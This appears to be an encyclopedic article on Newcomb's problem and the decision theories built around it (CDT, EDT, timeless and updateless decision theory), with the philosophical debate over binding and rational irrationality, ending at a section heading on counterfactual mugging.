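# Decision theories built to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and whether to obey them when their advice looks foolish

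## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. The main theories agree in everyday cases but disagree about some thought experiments in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. The best known is Newcomb's problem. The agent can take either a closed box alone or that box plus a sure $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Philosophers call taking only the closed box one-boxing, and taking both two-boxing.

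Two theories have long divided the field. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that the right act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so its followers take both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that the right act is the one with the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence, so its followers take only one. From about 2008, writers on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California, designed further theories that support taking one box for other reasons, the best known being timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. All three suit an agent who expects to meet good predictors. In some cases, however, they require an act that is plainly worse for the person performing it than the alternative, and philosophers still disagree about whether that person should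 do it.

### The set-up

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's own restatement. In it, a Being has correctly predicted your choices many times, and other people's choices in this same situation. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains $1,000,000 if the Being predicted that you would take only box 2, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both boxes or let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. You know all of this. The Being makes its prediction and either fills box 2 or leaves it empty, and then you choose whether to take both boxes or only box 2.

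Nozick said only that the Being's prediction is "almost certainly" right. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which makes it possible to calculate the expected payoffs.

### Expected utility, computed two ways

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. In these puzzles dollars usually stand in for utility, on the assumption that the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar as much as the last. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $50 is worth $5.

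EDT and CDT share that recipe and differ over which probabilities go into it. EDT takes conditional probabilities. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a: set aside every case in which she does something else, and ask how likely o is among the cases that remain. Writing U(o) for the utility of o, and summing over all the possible outcomes:

EDT value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

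An evidential decision theorist asks which act she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Causal decision theorists object that learning of an act can also tell you about things the act didn't cause. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a woman who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, you may well infer that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if nothing else about the world were different, taking the $1 instead of the $100 would leave her $99 poorer.

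CDT needs the second thought, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a notation for it. In a causal intervention, written do(a), the agent starts from a picture of what causes what, sets the act to a directly, recomputes everything the act causally affects, and leaves the rest unchanged.

CDT value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

An older formula serves the same purpose without Pearl's graphs. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome o of an act a by the probability that the sentence "if I were to do a, then o would happen" is true. Either formula gives the same result in Newcomb's problem, so long as the agent holds the contents of the box fixed when she imagines acting otherwise.

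### What each theory makes of the boxes

For EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the closed box is full and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty. With a 99% predictor:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first figure as $999,000 when they work through the evidential agent's reasoning, but give the correct $990,000 for the same calculation two pages later.) An agent who is already certain that she will two-box gives one-boxing probability zero. She cannot condition on it, so EDT's formula leaves its value undefined and she two-boxes by default. The sums above apply to an agent who still thinks she might do either.

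EDT favours one box even when the predictor is far less accurate than 99%. Let c be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × c. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 × c + $1,001,000 × (1 − c), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × c. The two are equal when c = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* found this cutoff and, Nozick noted, saw no problem left to solve. The exact number depends on treating utility as proportional to money, but a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the prize for being predicted to one-box is a thousand times the sum given up.

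The agent's act has no effect on what is in the closed box, so causal decision theory uses the same probability p that the box is full to calculate the expected value of each act.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. A causal decision theorist who knows herself will set p low, since the predictor can follow her reasoning. At p = 0.01 she values two boxes at $11,000 and one box at $10,000, so she takes both, expecting the million not to be there. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1980), in an early statement of the causal view, granted that after making the rational choice, two boxes, it is rational to bet that you will *not* get the million. If you had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that you would. He saw no reason for regret in this, since choosing differently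 could have changed only the fair odds, not what was in the box.

### The dominance argument

The case for taking both boxes doesn't depend on probabilities. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so the two choices have four possible payoffs.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

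In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some, and it seems hard to deny that a person should choose an act that dominates. Nozick imagined a version in which the far side of the closed box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone.

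But one can also draw the table with different columns, "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates. A natural rule for deciding which columns are legitimate, which Nozick tried out in 1969, is to trust dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Given a good predictor, whether the box is full is not independent of what you do, so the rule would block the argument for two-boxing.

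Nozick gave up the rule because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward the scholarly life. T did not carry the gene. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to playing baseball. He reasons that choosing the academic career would be evidence that S was his father, and so that he will die young, and he signs up to play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The father's identity was settled long ago, and playing baseball doesn't change it. On this view, it matters whether the act *influences* the state, and in Newcomb's problem it does not.

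Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance isn't neutral between the theories. Two-boxing is better in each column only if we imagine the choice changing while the prediction stays the same, which is how CDT imagines a different choice. Someone who imagines it differently will find different acts dominant. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the argument won't persuade a person who rejects the causal way of comparing acts. But that person has to deny that a sum of money already in a box should be held fixed when deciding whether to leave another $1,000 behind.

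### A lesion and a twin

The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, a better-known successor to Nozick's story about the two fathers. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the smoking lesion to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she must decide whether to smoke.

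Suppose that choosing to smoke or abstain indicates whether someone has the lesion as reliably as the choice of boxes indicates whether the million is there. The evidential expected values are then the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so a follower of EDT abstains. But abstaining has no effect on whether she has the lesion. She gives up a pleasure only to avoid evidence that she has it. A follower of CDT smokes, and most people agree with CDT in this case.

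Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice this desire before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. But the same reasoning, applied to Newcomb's problem, produces a version of EDT that takes both boxes, which loses the one-boxing verdict that attracted many people to the theory.

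Neither theory recommends both smoking and taking one box. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, since in each problem something beyond the agent's influence determines whether she gets the million, and she decides only about the thousand. Nozick had already cautioned against this kind of inference. He wrote that a clear case does not settle a hard one that resembles it, because whatever makes the first clear may also be a reason to decide the second differently. A predictor forms a view of what the agent will do, whereas a lesion does not, and the later theories rely heavily on that difference.

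CDT also does badly in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological double sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect, knowing that they both reason in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. Two followers of EDT would both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, because each takes her own cooperation as proof of the other's.

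The payoffs match the table for Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the predictor's, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. But the twin problem makes CDT look worse, because it involves another person thinking the same thoughts instead of a mysterious Being one might distrust.

Causal decision theorists mostly accept the result. In Wolfgang Schwarz's version, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, the twins serve one year each in prison if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz holds that rational twins confess and serve five years, and that this is just one of those situations in which it would be better to be irrational. He adds that a designer who wanted cooperative agents could leave the decision theory alone and change what the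 agents care about. If each twin minds the other's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total years in prison. When the other twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. When the other confesses, the total is ten either way, so silence is never worse. This is a sensible way to build cooperative agents, but it doesn't help the selfish twins the problem is about.

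### How opinion divides

More philosophers favor two-boxing than one-boxing, but neither view has a majority. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey reports that, of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, more than for any other main question in the survey. Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the same data by field, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one.

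Members of the public who volunteer an opinion lean the other way, toward one box. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favored one box and 37 favored two. *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video by Yost and Mebius for the YouTube channel Veritasium, reports a poll of the channel's audience that drew more than 24,000 responses, two-thirds of them for one box.

These lay opinions may not be firm. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two experiments with nearly identical stories. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants one-boxed. In the second, 66.3% of 92 two-boxed. For the second, the researchers added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine works from information it gathered beforehand, switched recruitment platforms, and asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is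 right. They suspect that the questions caused most of the change, by reminding people that the machine could be wrong and that their choice could not affect whether the money was there. It is hard to be sure, because they made all three changes at once, and in each experiment they excluded more than two-thirds of the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks or not following instructions. Even so, a swing of that size suggests that many people's first answer depends on how they picture the link between the choice and the money.

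Readers of LessWrong, the forum where the newer theories developed, heavily favored one-boxing over two-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in the forum's 2012 reader survey, 726 respondents (61.4%) chose one box and 78 (6.6%) chose two, while the rest were unsure, found the question confusing or didn't answer.

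## Plans that are rational to make and seem irrational to carry out, 1980s to 2012

Suppose you know you will face Newcomb's problem, and before the predictor begins to study you, someone offers to turn you into a person who takes one box. CDT favours accepting, since the change would cause the predictor to fill the box. But once the boxes are in front of you, CDT favours taking both. Philosophers were already arguing about similar cases in the 1980s, mostly without predictors and often involving nuclear weapons. They asked whether an act is rational because it comes from a plan or disposition that was rational to adopt.

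### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known case is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a large reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows he won't pay, because paying will be worse for him once he is home. The driver can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

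Parfit thought the man could not simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding would get him home. The man knows that paying will be a pure loss once he is home, and that he never accepts such a loss. He therefore knows he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Yudkowsky and Soares raised the stakes and added numbers. Their agent is dying, and staying in the desert would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, has no way to enforce payment there, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Assume that the driver misjudges honest promises as often as dishonest ones, and count being left behind as zero. At the roadside, the prospects of the two kinds of agent are:

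Would pay in the city: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

Would not pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Even with a much less accurate driver, an agent who would pay has better prospects than one who wouldn't, as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

Once the agent is in the city, nothing she does at the cash machine can undo the rescue, so according to CDT paying costs her $1,000 and brings her nothing. EDT also advises against paying, even though it favours one box in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer hasn't seen inside the closed box, so her choice is evidence about what it holds. The hitchhiker can see that she is in the city, so the probability that the driver rescued her is 1 whether she pays or not, and paying is evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. A clear-headed follower of either theory can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she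 will pay, and 99 times in 100 the driver leaves her there.

Either agent would bind herself at the roadside to pay if she could, and Yudkowsky and Soares base one of their arguments for functional decision theory on this fact. Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay even if she has not bound herself. But she made a promise to someone who saved her life, so it is hard to know how much of that feeling is about rationality and how much is about decency.

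### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) avoids this difficulty with a case that has no rescuer. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes to drink it, and you are free to change your mind.

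The million is harder to earn than it sounds, because if you plan to collect it and then leave the vial alone, you don't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our control. If they were orders we give ourselves, you could simply give the order at midnight. He took them to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, set the argument out in steps. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking can't affect whether you have won the money. You will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to. You can see this tonight. Nobody can intend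 to do something she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. So you can't form the intention, and you can't win the money.

The puzzle grew out of Kavka's earlier work on nuclear strategy. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. The nation is confident that the threat will work, provided it really intends to carry it out. If the enemy attacks anyway, the threat has failed and retaliating can't change that. The nation intends to retaliate only if attacked, so it can hope never to do so, but in the toxin puzzle the intention is unconditional, and anyone who manages to form it must expect to drink.

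### Rational irrationality

Parfit answered by judging the disposition and the act separately. He was examining the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. On that theory, it is irrational for the stranded man to pay, and also irrational for him not to make himself trustworthy if he can. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, and he supported the point with a case inspired by *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling's book on bargaining and threats.

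In an example Parfit called "rational irrationality", a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Even if he opens it, the robber will probably kill the family to get rid of the witnesses. The man has a drug that causes a short spell of madness, and he drinks it. Soon he is telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats and torture are now useless, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. So acting on a motive isn't always rational, even when it was rational to acquire and keep that motive.

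Parfit denied that a theory refutes itself if it tells people to become disposed to break its own rules. A doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate is not to blame if the patient stays put and dies. In some circumstances the Self-interest Theory might even require everyone to stop believing it, which would make it "self-effacing", but he did not think this would be evidence that the theory was false.

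The drugged man is a poor model for the hitchhiker because he cannot think clearly, whereas she can at the cash machine. Parfit's second case fits better. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to enslave his companion. The companion frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes it is rational to do so. Then the bomber briefly forgets this change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The companion refuses, knowing the bomber will carry out the threat, and they both die. Changing his character was worth the risk, but it is very hard to call his refusal rational.

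The man with the coconut ends up worse off than if he had never changed, whereas the hitchhiker who pays is much better off than if she had been unable to promise. Gauthier later based his theory on this difference.

### Gauthier's case for drinking the toxin

The philosopher David Gauthier had argued since 1975 that looking only at the consequences of each act is the wrong way to pursue one's own good. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he made the argument with a story adapted from David Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours in two weeks, and we would both gain by harvesting together. But I am selling my farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida. Once you have helped me, helping you would be work for no benefit to me. You can work this out, so you don't help me, and we each harvest alone.

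Gauthier held that I have got my reasons wrong. I want my life to go as well as possible, so I should judge a way of deliberating by how well my life goes if I use it, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. If I can be expected to reconsider once your work is done, I can't sincerely assure you of my help, and I lose yours. I would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but I can't choose to do both, because giving the assurance sincerely means intending to keep it. The best course I can choose therefore includes helping you. Parfit would have me make myself irrational to get your help. Gauthier thought it a mistake to accept a self-defeating account of rationality when one that isn't self-defeating is available.

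On this view you should drink the toxin. Gauthier asks whether you would spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight in the morning, if that would convince the donor. Most people would, for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the couch. He told those who thought drinking was mad that it was mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

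Under his rule, you should honour a commitment only if you can expect to end up better off than if you had never made one. The hitchhiker passes this test, since she is alive and only $1,000 poorer, and so does the toxin drinker. Someone whose threat has failed usually does not. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops contributing. The other stops anyway. If the first farmer now carries out his threat, he is worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. So he shouldn't carry it out, and if he knows this beforehand, he can't sincerely make the threat.

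In 1984 Gauthier argued that nuclear retaliation is rational if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, likewise held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification, while Kavka and David Lewis treated whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as independent questions. By 1994 Gauthier had retreated from his earlier view. He now accepted retaliation that harmed the person retaliating only as part of a general policy whose benefits outweighed that harm. This ruled out any threat that, if it failed, would oblige a person to bring utter disaster on herself.

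The limit also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, harvesting alone is worth 5 to me. Exchanging help is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 6.4, and neither of us can foresee which it will be. I would therefore like to promise to help you whatever happens. But if my luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves me with 0 instead of 5, so the rule lets me break it. You would then get 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 8. You can get 9 by staying at home, so you refuse. A promise that held even if my luck was bad would have benefited us both on average. Gauthier had once favoured a rule that allowed such promises, under which a person carries out any plan that was reasonable given what she knew when she made it. He gave it up because it would also require her to carry out a threat that she now knows was a mistake.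 Wei Dai's updateless decision theory later revived something close to the abandoned rule.

### The reply that the intention has already done its work

According to Levy, the case for drinking depends on the principle that if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, and those circumstances come about as you foresaw, then it is rational to do it. The standard reply is that a past reason to intend is not a present reason to act. The million dollars made the intention rational, but by the afternoon you have either won the money or not, and drinking would only add a day of pain. An intention is normally rational because the intended act is, and it doesn't follow that an act is rational because the intention was.

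Levy argues that appealing to a promise you made to yourself to drink doesn't help either. You made that promise only to serve your own interests, and by the afternoon breaking it serves them better.

Lewis had made much the same claim about deterrence, that it could be rational to intend to retaliate and irrational to do it. Gauthier objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answered that the policy doesn't require the acts. On his view, the intention or disposition brings the benefit, and the acts are its "unwelcome side-effects".

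Parfit also argued that no version of Gauthier's view gave the results Gauthier wanted. If it is enough that acquiring a disposition was reasonable at the time, the man on the island should die rather than hand over his coconut, a conclusion Gauthier at first accepted. Gauthier later required that the person still have reason to think the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life, which means he has gained from the disposition overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under the revised rule, he should still refuse to hand over the coconut and be blown up minutes before his rescue. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be worth having at the moment of action. That would spare the man on the island, but it would also excuse the hitchhiker from paying, because the trustworthiness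 that was useful to her in the desert is only a burden once she reaches the city.

These examples seriously weaken the idea that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. They don't solve the practical problem of how someone who believes that paying is irrational can sincerely intend to pay. Parfit allowed that she might need drugs or hypnosis, and that believing Gauthier's theory might be easier, but he denied that this would make the theory true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only when the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, they would have an excellent reason to acquire that belief, but it would still be false. William MacAskill later used the same distinction between acts and dispositions to argue against functional decision theory.

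### Resolute choice and binding

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if she started afresh. He contrasted her with a "sophisticated" agent, who predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she will then want to follow.

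The case for resolve is that it is cheaper. Suppose a notary at the roadside will make the hitchhiker's promise enforceable for $200. The sophisticated agent buys the service and reaches the city at a total cost of $1,200. The resolute agent gets there for $1,000, provided the driver can recognise her resolve. Gauthier pointed to the same saving when he compared making up your mind with a night on the couch, and the same objection applies. At the cash machine the resolute agent is as free as anyone to keep her money, and having planned to pay doesn't obviously give her a reason to hand it over.

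Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguished two meanings of "binding oneself". An agent may have an extra option that takes her straight to the outcome a plan would have produced, or she may have the willpower to follow any plan she makes. The first kind matters to a defence of the standard theories by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that if a theory leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability rather than in the theory.

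They had in mind cases like this one, which involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting this one adds to her total and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she accepts every piece and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking only the first hundred pieces, say.

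Meacham rejected the excuse, pointing out that neither standard theory always recommends itself, even to an agent who expects to follow it without lapses and to keep the same values. CDT ranks stopping after a hundred pieces above what Eve will do if she follows CDT. EDT also fails to recommend itself in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor foresees that EDT's followers will take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually get $1,000. An agent who takes only the first box whatever she sees does far better, judged in advance by EDT's own standard.

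Meacham considered an alternative that he called cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, whether or not she had the chance. Such an agent pays the driver without needing a notary or a special act of will, because her theory requires her to follow the plan. What she does can still depend on whether she evaluates plans causally or evidentially. Meacham noted that if the predictor made its prediction before she was born, a causal decision theorist can't influence it by binding herself, so she still takes both boxes.

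Wolfgang Spohn went further in a 2012 paper, *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, arguing that causal decision theorists should take one box in the ordinary problem. That problem usually comes as a surprise, so the agent has no time to bind herself after hearing of it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes Spohn's proposal as pre-emptive binding, meaning that we should become people who take one box in any Newcomb problem, even if we have no idea whether we will ever face one. This can appeal to a causal decision theorist because a disposition she acquires today can influence a prediction someone makes tomorrow.

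Schwarz accepts that a rational agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction if she could. But he thinks that by the time the boxes arrive she is carrying out a plan like an automaton rather than making a decision, so her one-boxing doesn't show that one-boxing is a rational choice. He also doubts that binding oneself in advance is a good bet. In a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it judges that you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone sensible takes both of the demon's boxes, so people disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and people disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. Nobody can say which disposition earns more without knowing which problem is more likely to come up.

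A reader replied under Schwarz's post that we do know something about this, because people constantly judge one another's character when deciding whom to trust, and hardly anyone rewards a disposition to grab what one can. That seems right, and it makes the hitchhiker a better guide to ordinary life than the demon. Schwarz answered that real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and the other person, so everyday trust may not pose a Newcomb problem at all. A hitchhiker who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word does best by paying once she is in the city, so paying is rational under CDT.

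## Timeless and updateless decision theory, 2008 to 2010

Theories similar to Meacham's cohesive decision theory were also developed outside academic philosophy. Between 2008 and 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, each designed a theory meant to make binding oneself unnecessary. Both had AI in mind. A program that can rewrite its own code can easily bind itself, so it makes sense to ask which decision rule it would end up with and to build it with that rule from the start.

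### Winning as the test

Yudkowsky published his motives before his theory. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he wrote that "rational agents should WIN", whatever their goals, including unselfish ones. He thought that a rational agent should not be committed to any particular "ritual of cognition". If the choices a method of reasoning leads to predictably leave its users poorer, he thought they should drop the method rather than redefine winning so that they have won.

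Causal decision theorists usually say that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky agreed that some rewards would be unfair. A being might pay only people with a certain gene, or only those who choose by listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order, and give nothing to someone who made the same choice for another reason. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision.

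Yudkowsky also responded to a dialogue by James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist. In it, Rachel has taken the extra $1,000 and found no million, while Irene refused it and is rich. Rachel admits she would like to be the type of person who refuses. Joyce held that this doesn't make her choice a mistake, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Yudkowsky's advice was to "just do the act you envy", because the only thing Irene has that Rachel lacks is a choice Rachel could also have made.

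Rachel can answer that by the time she chooses, her closed box is empty, and taking it alone would get her nothing. She envies Irene for taking one box *when it was full*. Yudkowsky's advice will persuade her only if she already thinks that her choice and the prediction must match, and the essay gives no theory on which they must. He conceded that his argument was not a knockdown one. He said he had worked out such a theory but that writing it up would take a small book.

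### How timeless decision theory works

Yudkowsky summarised timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Both explain the idea behind it with a pair of calculators. In the 2010 paper, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two are equally likely. You give a probability of 50% to both screens showing 669,186, because whatever one shows, the other will show too. If the results were independent, like two coin tosses, you would give it 25%.

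An ordinary causal graph can't represent this correlation. If two events are correlated and neither causes the other, the graph attributes this to common causes, and the correlation should disappear once you know the state of all of them. Here you know the complete physical state of both machines, yet the correlation remains. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your ignorance of what 678 × 987 comes to, which behaves in the graph as an unobserved cause would, although the number doesn't physically affect the screens.

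He then treated an agent's decision the same way. Her brain runs a computation whose output is her choice. A predictor can foresee that choice reliably only by running the same computation, or one guaranteed to give the same output. The graph of Newcomb's problem therefore has a node for the output of her computation, with one arrow to her act and another to the earlier prediction. Her act still doesn't cause the prediction, but both depend on the output. A timeless agent chooses as if she were setting that output wherever the computation runs.

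The value of an act is then:

TDT value of a = Σ P(if this computation returned a, o would result) × U(o)

This is Gibbard and Harper's formula with "this computation returned a" in place of "I were to do a". The agent finds the probability by cutting the output node off from everything that determines it, setting it to a, and recalculating everything that depends on it.

If the predictor certainly ran her computation, one box is worth $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000. But she doesn't need to be certain. Let q be the probability that the predictor's computation matches hers, and suppose that otherwise her output doesn't affect whether the box is full. Returning "one box" gains her $1,000,000 × q on average and costs her $1,000, so she takes one box whenever q is greater than 0.1%. The same reasoning leads twins to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because they run the same computation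 and so make the same choice.

In problems like the smoking lesion, TDT agrees with CDT. Yudkowsky preferred an example about chewing gum, since smoking does cause cancer. In his example, a gene makes people fond of gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, abscesses kill 89% of those who chew gum and 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum protects both groups, but chewers die far more often overall because most of them carry the gene. The gene affects which computation a person's brain runs, but the output of that computation doesn't affect who carries the gene, so an agent following TDT chews.

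This gives an answer to Nozick, who had challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like this one. The prediction depends on the output of the agent's computation, but the gene doesn't. Yudkowsky pointed out that causal decision theorists already treat the two cases differently when they can plan ahead. Before the prediction is made, they would bind themselves to take one box if they could, but they would see no point in binding themselves to avoid gum.

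He also argued that CDT leads agents to make bad forecasts. Suppose the predictor has filled the closed box for 63 of the last 100 people, and a causal agent takes 63% as the chance that her own box is full. Someone offers her a $100 side bet that pays $500 if she takes both boxes and finds the closed one full. She calculates an average gain of $215, but the predictor has foreseen that she will take both boxes and left the closed one empty, so she loses her $100. This criticism is fair against a causal agent who ignores the evidence her own choice provides, but one who takes that evidence into account will refuse the bet and still take both boxes.

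### What a timeless agent does with evidence

Parfit's hitchhiker shows how TDT handles facts the agent has observed. Yudkowsky explained this in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to Gary Drescher, who had proposed his own theory. The agent holds fixed the facts that led to her computation, but she recalculates anything that depends on its output, even if she has already observed it.

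The rescue is one of those facts, because the driver picked her up based on a forecast of what she would do at the cash machine. She reasons that if her computation returned "keep the money", the driver would have left her in the desert. She prefers being home and $1,000 poorer to being stranded, so she pays. She doesn't need a promise or a notary, and she would pay even if she had not known at the time that the driver was making a forecast.

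This is a strange way to use evidence, since she is certain that she is in the city, yet she rejects keeping the money because of a world in which she never got there. Causal decision theorists will say that she is giving up $1,000 to avoid something that can no longer happen. Yudkowsky replied that every theory of choice requires an agent to imagine outputs that her computation doesn't in fact have. Only one of the options she considers is logically possible, and she can't tell which until she has decided. The problem of how to reason about the impossible ones later became one of the main objections to functional decision theory.

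### Counterfactual mugging

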